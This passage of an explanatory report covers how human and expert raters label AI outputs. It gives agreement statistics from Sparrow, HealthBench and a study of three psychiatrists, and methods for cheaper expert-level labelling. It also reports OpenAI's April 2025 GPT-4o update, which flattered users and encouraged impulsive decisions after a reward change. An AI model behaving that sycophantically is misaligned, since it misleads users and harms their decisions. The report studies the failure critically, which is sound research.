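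OpenAI's earlier project on summaries gives a rough idea of how many errors raters share. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters agreed 77% of the time. If each rater had the same 72% chance of agreeing on every pair and their errors were independent, the majority would have reached about 81%. Voting helped less than that because raters tended to err on the same pairs.

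DeepMind recruited crowdworkers, not experts in medicine or law, as raters for its chatbot Sparrow. It accepted only native English speakers in the United Kingdom with at least an undergraduate degree. Before starting, the raters worked through five to ten practice tasks with explained answers. For the preference and rule-rating tasks, DeepMind kept data only from raters who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks.

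DeepMind's raters judged Sparrow against 23 named rules, including ones against making threats, offering financial advice and pretending to have a body. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* compared this approach with a single general rule against harmful statements. Two raters independently judged each of 1,078 conversations.

| What raters judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
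|---|---|
| Whether the chatbot broke any of the specific harm rules | 0.53 |
| Whether it broke the general rule against harm | 0.37 |
| Which of three responses was best (a separate task) | 0.44 |

Naming the rule helped, as detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hateful posts. But agreement remained modest, and was low for some subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions (statements that convey bias indirectly). Specific rules also improved the reward model. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, it correctly identified the one with the violation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only to recognise whether a conversation was safe.

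When raters tried to make the finished Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. The same raters decided whether they had succeeded, so any violation they missed counted as compliance. If they had caught half of the violations and raised no false alarms, the true rate would have been 16%. The researchers acknowledge that their methods cover only harms "detectable by raters without significant help". They also found subtle cases hard themselves. In one discussion of whether Sparrow had made an assumption about a user, one researcher corrected another, and a third pointed out a flaw that both had missed.

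### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written standard for how its models should behave, discourages such sycophancy, so this behaviour violated an existing rule.

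OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chatbots on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and following the Model Spec. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also made other changes, including to how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

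An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering one 1.5 points ahead. If the main reward has a weight of 70% and users' ratings 30%, the honest answer leads overall:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = +0.25

With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by the same margin:

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25

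A modest change in weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either answer.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the update. Some of the company's expert testers, experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy, though, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update on the basis of the favourable figures despite the testers' unease.

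The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and ended the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns like those its testers had raised block a release, even if users seemed happy.

The episode shows that users can approve of a model that breaks its developer's own standard, and that a company can release the model because of that approval. It also supports paying attention to experts who cannot yet explain their objection. But one case cannot provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts, or how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers have doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one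 were weak evidence of a problem.

The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not describe an experiment that removed only the user ratings. The trial also did not test whether lay people can recognise sycophancy, because OpenAI measured what users liked and did not ask them whether the model had broken a rule. Many people objected once the update was public. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. A user may welcome a compliment once and find it grating by the tenth time, and a thumbs-up on a single answer cannot record that. Some of the difference between the testers and the users may therefore have come from what each group was judging, and for how long, rather than from expertise.

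### The move towards specialists

Press reports from 2026 describe a growing market for specialist raters. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups are paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes this demand to chatbots trained on general ratings, which had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week.

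China's data-labelling industry is changing in a similar way. 母 (2026), in *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了*, quotes a company head who estimates that machines can now handle 80% of general labelling, leaving the difficult 20% to people who know the field. Labelling medical images, for instance, requires knowledge of anatomy. Monthly pay ranges from 2,000 yuan for basic work to 50,000 for the most specialised. But much of this work involves tasks such as outlining cars for self-driving systems, so it is only indirect evidence about preference ratings.

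These reports document demand for specialists, but they do not show what share of preference labels comes from them or whether the labels have improved. Specialists also do general work. 凤凰网 describes a former journalist and content marketer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who joined Mercor to write model answers and criteria for judging them. The project stopped suddenly two days after she started, and a supervisor later said it had been cancelled. Her next assignment was to rate chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English.

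## How far experts agree with one another

Developers who hire specialists usually want them to apply one professional standard. If they apply different standards, the model learns a mixture that depends on who was hired. In MultiPref, the two experts who rated each pair disagreed about half the time, but they were mostly expressing general preferences. Disagreement is harder to explain among doctors who use the same written criteria.

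### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate AI answers to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders, ADHD and other problems. The messages varied in severity and directness. For example, a heavy drinker only hints at a changed after-work routine in one version and complains openly of drinking far more than before in another. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, all since superseded, each wrote 90 answers.

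The psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, using a rubric that described each level. They first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice answers and discussing their differences. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written which answer.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Mean score, rater A | Mean score, rater B | Mean score, rater C |
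|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
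| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

A common guideline treats an intraclass correlation (ICC) below 0.40 as poor, and every single-rater figure is below that. Averaging helps in a predictable way. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By this formula, reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent under the guideline, would take 8 psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries. Their average rating would then be stable, but the psychiatrists could still be applying different standards.

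Raters also disagreed more on some topics than others. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three raters' scores from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 give a distance of 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67. The average distance was 0.598 for answers to people with suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics, although hallucinations scored slightly higher, at 0.602. Disagreement was high where mistakes could be most dangerous, but scores still typically differed by about one point on a five-point scale.

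### One rater's rule about reminders

The "boundaries" factor covers how clearly an answer explains the limits of an AI's role and when it recommends professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a score of 2. C said in a later interview that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly "reminded the user that they were AI" and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. C wanted a chatbot to state its limits every time because it cannot determine how isolated its users are or what help they can get. Rater A required only that an answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

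Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two held different values. That is plausible, but the wording of the rubric could also have caused much of the gap. Level 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Level 4 describes one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a therapist, diagnoses nothing and doesn't say it comes from an AI partly fits both descriptions. One careful rater could give it a 2 and another a 4, even if they agreed about how chatbots should behave.

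Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But a fixed difference in strictness can also produce a negative alpha. If two raters gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, although nobody's score would depend on the answer. The ICC was slightly positive, so the raters' rankings of the answers were slightly similar. When rater A gave a 4, rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so A's score made almost no difference to C's.

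### Three outlooks and their average

The interviews suggested that each psychiatrist had a different idea of what makes a good answer.

- **Rater A put safety first.** A began by asking "could this hurt someone?" and did not penalise a harmless answer for missing a chance to help more.
- **Rater B cared most about engagement.** B wanted the person to go on to seek help, so a safe answer could fail by being so cold that the person closed the chat.
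- **Rater C emphasised culture and development.** C thought that an answer could suit one community and be completely wrong for another.

An average rating can describe an answer in a way that none of the experts would accept. Suppose that A and B give an answer a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2 because it has no reminder. The average is 3.3, and level 3 of the rubric describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. None of the three judged the answer that way. A safety filter that required an average of at least 3 would pass the answer, against C's judgment, and one that required at least 4 would block it, against A's and B's.

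Fixed differences in strictness cause less trouble in preference training, which uses only the difference between two answers. If C gives both answers a 2, including C's scores in the average shrinks the gap between them by a third but does not change which one wins. The outlooks conflict more seriously when they rank the answers differently. Suppose that raters are comparing a warm answer without a reminder to a cooler one with a reminder, and give these invented scores for overall quality:

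| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, no reminder | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.67 |
| Cooler, with reminder | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |

The averages are equal, so the model would learn that neither answer is better, even though B and C each have a clear preference.

### Were the differences really philosophical?

Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than mistakes, so more training or discussion would not remove it. They call their result an existence proof and ask others to repeat the study with more experts. The disagreement is well documented, but the evidence for its cause is weaker.

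The researchers chose the three psychiatrists for their variety, and all had trained in the United States. Only one represented each outlook, so C's scores may not be typical of psychiatrists who emphasise culture. The psychiatrists were interviewed after the ratings and may have been finding reasons for scores they had given more intuitively. The researchers used the interviews specifically to explain the statistical patterns. Because nobody rated the same answer twice, there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency.

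The harm scores do not fit the proposed explanation well. In the printed rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Unless C reversed the scale, C's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm mean that C considered the answers less harmful than A did, even though A was the one who put safety first. Jafari and colleagues read these scores as a sign that C thought the answers especially dangerous.

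Some factors may also have been too loosely defined to measure separately. Severity and likelihood of harm are different, since a severe harm can be very unlikely. Yet the scores for the two had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists probably based both on a single overall impression of risk.

A low ICC can also mean that the answers were similar in quality. Suppose that differences between raters, including random error, add a variance of 0.5 to the scores. If the real quality of the answers has a variance of 1, the ICC is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. If the variance in quality is only 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.17, although the raters disagree as much as before. This probably affected the harm factors, where average scores were close to the maximum. A fairer test would include answers that every psychiatrist considers dangerous.

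A lack of variation cannot explain the gaps between the average scores of psychiatrists A and C, which were 1.69 points for boundaries and 1.24 points for empathy. These gaps are large for doctors who had just spent 90 minutes discussing the same scales. No crowdworkers rated the answers, so the study does not show whether psychiatrists agree with one another more than lay people do, or whether they detect more unsafe advice.

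### What experts write and how they score

If experts could state their standards completely, a developer could train a model to apply them. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested how much such statements help. Their nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, had scored business proposals that AI systems wrote from patents. The six criteria included technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The proposals had no rule to break, so the target was each expert's own judgment.

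The experts later filled in a questionnaire about their background, how they scored each criterion and why they would give particular scores to some examples. Lin and colleagues then tried to get a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce each expert's scores. One method was model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's parameters. When the researchers added an expert's stated criteria to the background information used for editing, the model matched the scores less often for seven of the nine experts, more often for one and equally often for one. When they added the expert's reasoning as well, the model again matched less often for seven experts and more often for one than with background information alone.

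Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words, and that their questionnaire answers may have been justifications they came up with afterwards. The same doubt applies to the psychiatrists' interviews. But the model's limits could also explain the result. It matched only 4.1% of the innovativeness scores, which is worse than random guessing on any ordinary rating scale, so it was probably making a consistent error. A stronger model might have used the written criteria better.

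They also report that criteria an expert can judge from the proposal itself were easier to reproduce than those requiring outside knowledge or values. This grouping is questionable. They call market size a subjective criterion when they introduce the data, but group it with the criteria judged from the proposal after the model had done fairly well on it.

Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months after the original scoring. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. Lin and colleagues do not report how many scores this covers, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as eight. But if experts often change their own scores by a point, two experts can differ by a point without belonging to different schools of thought.

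### Physicians who rated answers for OpenAI

HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health that OpenAI released in 2025, includes far more medical judgments than these small studies. Physicians decided whether a chatbot's answer met a particular criterion, such as one about referring people to emergency care. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, nearly all with exactly two raters, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

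The experts agreed on 77.5% of cases. Because 77.0% of all verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases, so kappa is only about 0.36. Some of that agreement arises only because some criteria are easier to meet than others.

Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and leaving out the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The psychiatrists' scores varied much more between raters. One likely reason is that HealthBench asked a narrow question with two options, which left less room for personal standards than a five-point score for "boundaries". But the raters, topics and answers also differed, so the comparison does not prove this.

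Missing information mattered more than medical uncertainty. A separate group judgment by physicians had sorted some of the conversations by type of uncertainty.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Doctors can agree that the evidence on a treatment is uncertain and that a good answer should reflect this. But if the user's age or medical history is missing, each doctor may imagine a different patient, as Psychiatrist B pointed out in the interviews. Every answer in that study responded to a single message, so some of what looked like a clash of philosophies may have come from the psychiatrists imagining different patients. In HealthBench, though, missing context explains only a small part of the disagreement, since the type of uncertainty accounted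 for about 3% of the variation.

OpenAI also measured agreement among psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 answers in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on ChatGPT. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which calls this fair reliability. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later work with the same network of clinicians but gives no agreement figure.

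### Why these figures are not comparable

The 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians can't be compared directly with the psychiatrists' reliability of 0.087–0.295, because the percentage of matching verdicts depends on how many options raters have and how often they use each one. OpenAI does not say what share of the answers its experts considered desirable. If they considered half desirable, 71–77% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.42–0.54. If they considered 80% desirable, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be 0.09–0.28.

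The psychiatrists had five options instead of two, and any two of them gave the same score 32–38% of the time. That figure treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, while the ICC treats them as a small one. The study's version of the ICC is also lower when one rater is consistently stricter than the others, and it depends on how much the answers vary. Researchers could compare the groups properly only if both judged the same answers on the same scale.

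Figures that look alike can measure different things. Borgohain and Mariathas quote a range of 55–75% for agreement between physicians, taken from OpenAI's original HealthBench report. This is probably an F1 score, which in this version gives matches on the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as matches on "met". It cannot be the simple share of matching verdicts, because by their own count physicians gave the same verdict on at least 70% of cases in every group of criteria. They also compare their 2.4%, which measures how much physicians differ in strictness, with an ICC of 0.43 from another study, which measures how well clinicians agree.

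### Is agreement necessary for expertise?

Poor agreement might mean that some of the raters are not really experts. In 1974, the psychologist Einhorn proposed that experts must judge the same case consistently, notice and group the same signs, and give those signs similar weight, as Broomell and Budescu explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* He therefore considered agreement between experts necessary for expertise. His own example did not fit this view well, because the expert pathologists reviewing biopsy slides weighted the signs very differently.

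Einhorn's argument is strong when a question has one right answer. If two pathologists give incompatible diagnoses for the same slide, at least one of them is wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas report that in field trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, agreement on major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28. By Einhorn's argument, that would cast doubt on psychiatrists' expertise in diagnosing depression, although it might also mean that the manual defines depression too vaguely.

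Weiss and Shanteau reply that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is not sufficient because people can agree on poor answers, as Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) note in *Criteria for performance evaluation*. They prefer a measure that needs no answer key:

expertise index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a person's judgments differ between cases, and inconsistency is how much they differ when a case is repeated. Weiss and colleagues tested the index on tasks with known answers. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.46 for students doing mental arithmetic and 0.68 for golfers putting towards a target. But ranking people by how close they came to the group's average also matched accuracy well, so agreement was a good guide when most of the group knew what they were doing.

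A rater who misses every subtle violation can still score well on the index, as on other tests of consistency. Weiss and colleagues accept that a high score does not guarantee correct judgments.

Agreement may not be necessary either, because legitimate schools of practice can differ. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* cites a study in which tree experts who worked in maintenance, landscaping or taxonomy broadly agreed on how to classify local trees, but only the landscapers tended to group them by usefulness. The experts were sorting the trees for different purposes, and none of them was mistaken. A and B may also have been working for different purposes when one looked for danger and the other for signs that a person would seek help.

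This reply could excuse any error if a rater only had to claim membership of a different school. A stricter test would check whether several people trained in the same school agree with one another more than with outsiders, and whether they can state their rule before seeing the answers. Jafari and colleagues could not run this test because they had only one psychiatrist for each outlook.

Forecasting offers further evidence against relying on agreement. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared panels of forecasters with what later happened and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Similar opinions also make each extra expert less useful. Broomell and Budescu give a formula for the number of independent experts who would be as informative as J experts whose opinions have a correlation of ρ:

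n = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

In one example, 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising sales, with an average correlation of 0.60 between forecasters. By a formula that adjusts for this correlation, the 13 were worth about 1.6 independent forecasters.

Einhorn's condition suits some questions about a chatbot's answer better than others. Competent pharmacists should agree on whether an answer recommends a fatal dose, so if they disagree, there is a problem with the raters or the instructions. But psychiatrists can disagree about whether every answer should remind the user that it comes from an AI, even if they are all competent.

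### Telling the causes of disagreement apart

When one expert flags an answer and another approves it, the second may have missed a violation, the rule may be ambiguous, or the two may disagree about what the rule should be. Researchers can distinguish these causes by asking the experts a few follow-up questions, but not from agreement statistics.

1. **Repeat some answers.** If raters often reverse their own verdicts, some of the disagreement is inconsistency and needs no deeper explanation.
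2. **Record the passage and the rule.** Each rater marks the words that caused a flag and names the rule they break. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Nuance*, also recommend asking raters for their reasons and for relevant experiences, values and beliefs.
3. **Show the flag to the rater who approved the answer.** The rater sees the marked passage, but not who marked it, and decides whether it breaks the rule as written.
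4. **Write out each interpretation.** If both raters keep their verdicts, the developer turns the two readings into separate, explicit rules. Both raters then apply both rules to new answers.
5. **Ask which rule is better.** This question comes last and has its own answer box, so that raters don't express their opinion of a rule through their verdicts.

| | Missed violation | Ambiguous rule | Dispute over the rule |
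|---|---|---|---|
| Example from Wikipedia | An editor overlooks "pointed out" | Editors differ on whether a claim is contested enough for "pointed out" to matter | An editor thinks the policy should allow "pointed out" |
| After seeing the flag | The rater changes the verdict | Both raters keep their verdicts and cite the same rule | Both keep their verdicts, and one objects to the rule |
| With explicit versions of the rule | The rater may go on missing violations | The raters mostly agree | They agree on what each version requires but not on which to adopt |
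| What the developer should do | Correct the label and count a miss | Clarify the rule and rate the answers again | Decide who has the authority to choose |

Raters may change their minds just because someone else has objected. The developer can check for this by also showing them harmless passages that nobody flagged, presented as if someone had. If a rater accepts 20% of these false flags, the rater probably made some of their other changes out of deference too. Raters may also defer to each other in open discussion. In *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, two raters checked whether forensic experts had provided certain kinds of information. They agreed on 84.0% of classifications for the written reports and 78.1% for the testimony, and on all of them after discussion. One would expect full agreement after discussion if they had overlooked things or read the categories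 differently, but it could also happen if one rater was more persuasive.

The causes can occur together, as they may have for the psychiatrists' "boundaries" scores. A developer could replace that factor with two yes-or-no questions: whether the answer states that it comes from an AI, and whether it recommends professional help when needed. A and C would probably agree on the first question for nearly every answer, because they would only have to look for a sentence. Their remaining disagreement would be about whether that statement should be required.

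Experts can settle such a dispute without abandoning their clinical philosophies, although Jafari and colleagues argue otherwise. People can apply a rule they would not have chosen, as judges do with statutes. Expert A could report that a reminder is missing while still thinking it unnecessary. The developer, or whoever has authority over the chatbot's behaviour, would decide whether to require one.

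Suppose, with invented numbers, that two psychiatrists disagree about 30 of 100 answers. If one accepts the other's flag on 16 of those answers and a clearer rule settles another 10, only 4 disagreements remain. If one accepts the other's flag on only 2 answers and a clearer rule settles 3, 25 remain. The psychiatrists originally agreed on 70% of the answers in both cases, but only in the first would better inspection and clearer instructions give the developer something close to one standard.

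In the second case, the developer could choose one of the standards, or train separate reward models for different uses. A crisis line might follow A's standard, and a service for people reluctant to seek treatment might follow B's. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start and storing it with each rating, which would make either option possible. A general chatbot is harder to design this way, because there is often no way to tell which kind of user is talking to it.

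## Ways to get expert-level detection at lower cost

Even with a settled standard, a developer needs enough people who can apply it, and experts are scarce and expensive. Researchers have tried pooling lay ratings, training lay raters, writing guides based on experts' knowledge, and saving experts for the hardest items. These methods work best on violations that at least one lay rater notices.

### When a lay group matches professionals

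The strongest case for crowds comes from fact-checking. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 American crowdworkers each judged 20 articles from the headline and opening lines alone. Everyone scored the articles on seven scales related to accuracy, which the researchers averaged into one score.

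Individual crowdworkers were often wrong, but small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans did well. When workers could see who had published an article, the average score of eight workers correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and the average of 22 workers correlated at 0.66. The fact-checkers' scores correlated with one another at 0.62. A group of ten workers cost about $0.90 per article.

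The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' scores is less noisy than the scores of any one of them. If a fourth fact-checker's scores correlated at 0.62 with those of each of the first three, they would correlate at about 0.72 with the average. The groups of 22 therefore came close to matching a single fact-checker but did not do better than one.

Allen and colleagues also tested how well the scores separated true articles from the rest, using a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. They classed an article as true if that was the fact-checkers' most common verdict. A group of 26 scored a true article higher than one of the others 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% where all three fact-checkers had agreed, and 74–78% where they had not.

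Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person. Suppose that ratings vary for three unrelated reasons: real differences between the articles (with variance S), errors that all raters share (B) and personal errors (N). The average of k raters then has this correlation with the truth:

√(S / (S + B + N/k))

Adding raters shrinks only the last term. The table uses invented values of S = 1 and N = 9.

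| Raters averaged | No shared error (B = 0) | Large shared error (B = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The two crowds are hard to distinguish by looking at individual raters, but pooling ratings makes only the first crowd accurate. Allen's crowd was probably more like the first. Ordinary knowledge is often enough to make a false headline seem implausible, and the errors of Democrats and Republicans partly cancel in a balanced group.

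Averaging works on a specialised convention only if lay raters have at least a faint sense of the rule, don't share a liking for the text that breaks it, and can see whatever makes it a violation. Wikipedia's neutrality rule seems to meet these conditions poorly, since pooling ten crowdworkers' answers helped only a little when Recasens and colleagues asked them to identify the biased word. A mistranslation that reads well in English fails the last condition completely if raters see only the English, no matter how many of them there are.

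Social media companies have since widely adopted crowdsourced fact-checking. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its expert fact-checking programme with notes written by users. But *Trust the crowd* cites evidence that users more often check claims from people they disagree with. Allen's workers could not select claims this way because they were randomly assigned articles to rate.

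### Training and screening lay raters

Choosing more politically knowledgeable workers made Allen's groups cheaper but not clearly more accurate. Groups drawn from the more knowledgeable half of the workers needed about half as many members to match the agreement among fact-checkers. Once these groups reached 26 members, they did not do significantly better than mixed groups.

Training can teach raters a rule they don't know. Volunteers on Cochrane Crowd, a website run by the health-research organisation Cochrane, sort papers for reviews of medical evidence. Noel-Storr, Redmond and colleagues asked 78 of them to find studies about training health workers to interpret fetal heart monitoring (*Crowdsourcing citation-screening in a mixed-studies systematic review*, 2021). The volunteers had experience of an easier sorting task, and they practised on 20 records before starting. Three volunteers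 judged each of 9,546 titles and abstracts. If they disagreed or anyone was unsure, a highly experienced volunteer decided.

The crowd kept 42 of the 50 eligible studies, a hit rate of 84%. Volunteers had flagged or doubted all eight missed studies, but the resolver rejected them. Noel-Storr and colleagues then repeated the task with 85 new volunteers and two resolvers, who worked separately and had to agree before dropping a paper. The crowd then kept 48 of the 50. The false-alarm rate, the share of ineligible studies that the crowd kept, stayed below 2% in both rounds.

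The second resolver fixed one weakness but could not help with the last two studies, which no resolver saw because all three volunteers had rejected them.

The crowd finished its first round in 33 hours, compared with 410 for the research team, but put in more working time in total. Volunteers spent about 6 seconds on each record and researchers about 4. With three volunteers or two researchers per record, that comes to roughly 48 hours of work for the crowd and 21 for the team. The method saves expert time and gets results sooner, but it also requires building the training.

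Results depend on the rule and the training. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, Cochrane's volunteers applied a more complicated rule after only five practice records. They found 109 of 123 eligible studies (89%) and had a false-alarm rate of 4%. The review team attributes the misses to the harder rule and the short training, which is plausible, though nobody tested other amounts of practice. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, a randomised trial on the same platform, people working alone after a training exercise missed 13% of relevant studies.

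Cochrane sometimes sets a pass mark as well. According to *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, volunteers could join only if they had scored at least 80% in training for an earlier COVID-19 task. Such a test is useful when a rule can be explained in a few pages and raters can usually apply it using only an abstract. It is less reliable for neutrality, where a rater may need to know which claims are in dispute.

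Choosing raters who already have practice in the exact task can work better than testing general ability. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had frequent users of language models label 300 articles as human or AI-written. The majority vote of five such people, who had no special training, was wrong about only one article.

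Russell's raters also had to explain each decision in a paragraph. Their success reflects both their experience and this requirement, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Marking and justifying errors makes a rater's verdicts easier to check, but it doesn't make a hurried rater thorough. WMT's annotators also marked errors, but in the study by Popov and colleagues they found far fewer severe ones than trained lay assessors who took several times as long.

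### Experts write the guide and models apply it

Experts can also write a rubric or labelling guide and leave the labelling to cheaper raters. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates costs for a fairly simple task, labelling the opinions a text expresses about particular features of a product or service. Labels from three crowdworkers cost £0.41 per example. A language model running on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most about $0.0025, and GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, about $0.36.

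These savings are worthwhile only if the model applies the guide as its writers would. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two experienced teachers with doctorates had written a guide to 29 things a tutor might do, such as giving a hint or asking a student to explain an answer. They spent six months labelling transcripts, discussing disagreements and improving the guide.

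He and colleagues went back to the first version of the guide and looked for a faster way to improve it. They had six language models from different companies use it to label 6,595 tutor remarks that the experts had not seen. For each remark, they measured how far the models disagreed:

D = −Σ p log₂(p) / log₂(6)

Here p is the share of the six models that chose a given label, and the sum covers every label that at least one model chose. D is 0 if all six agree and 1 if all six differ. A five-to-one split gives 0.25 and a three-to-three split gives 0.39.

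The researchers used the remarks with high disagreement to get three kinds of expert help with the guide. Experts edited changes that a model had proposed, answered a model's questions about unclear rules, or labelled 60 disputed remarks each and gave their reasons. In the last two cases, a model then rewrote the guide using the experts' input. To test each version, the researchers had the six models use it to label 4,032 other remarks, then compared the models' combined labels with the experts' labels.

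| Guide | Time per expert | Labels matching the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained disputed remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | About 300 hours, for the whole project | 57.8% |

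Asking experts to judge difficult cases and explain their judgments raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, while asking them to approve a model's wording barely helped. The gain was largest for the labels on which the models had disagreed most, where the F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, rose from 0.30 to 0.57.

Three hours of work did not really replace 300, because the two experts had already finished the six-month project and used what they learned from it in the shorter task. They also used the three methods in the same order, with labelling last. The experts' own guide may also have been at a disadvantage, because many of the test labels predated its final revision and the experts did not update them. The study covers one project and two people, and even with the best guide, the models' labels differed from the experts' more than a third of the time.

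Using experts' wording therefore doesn't guarantee judgments like theirs. An LLM judge may still have its own biases, such as the slight tendency Jha found to agree with crowdworkers over experts. A developer should test the finished guide on items that experts have labelled separately, and count misses and false alarms for each rule.

### Sending selected items to better raters

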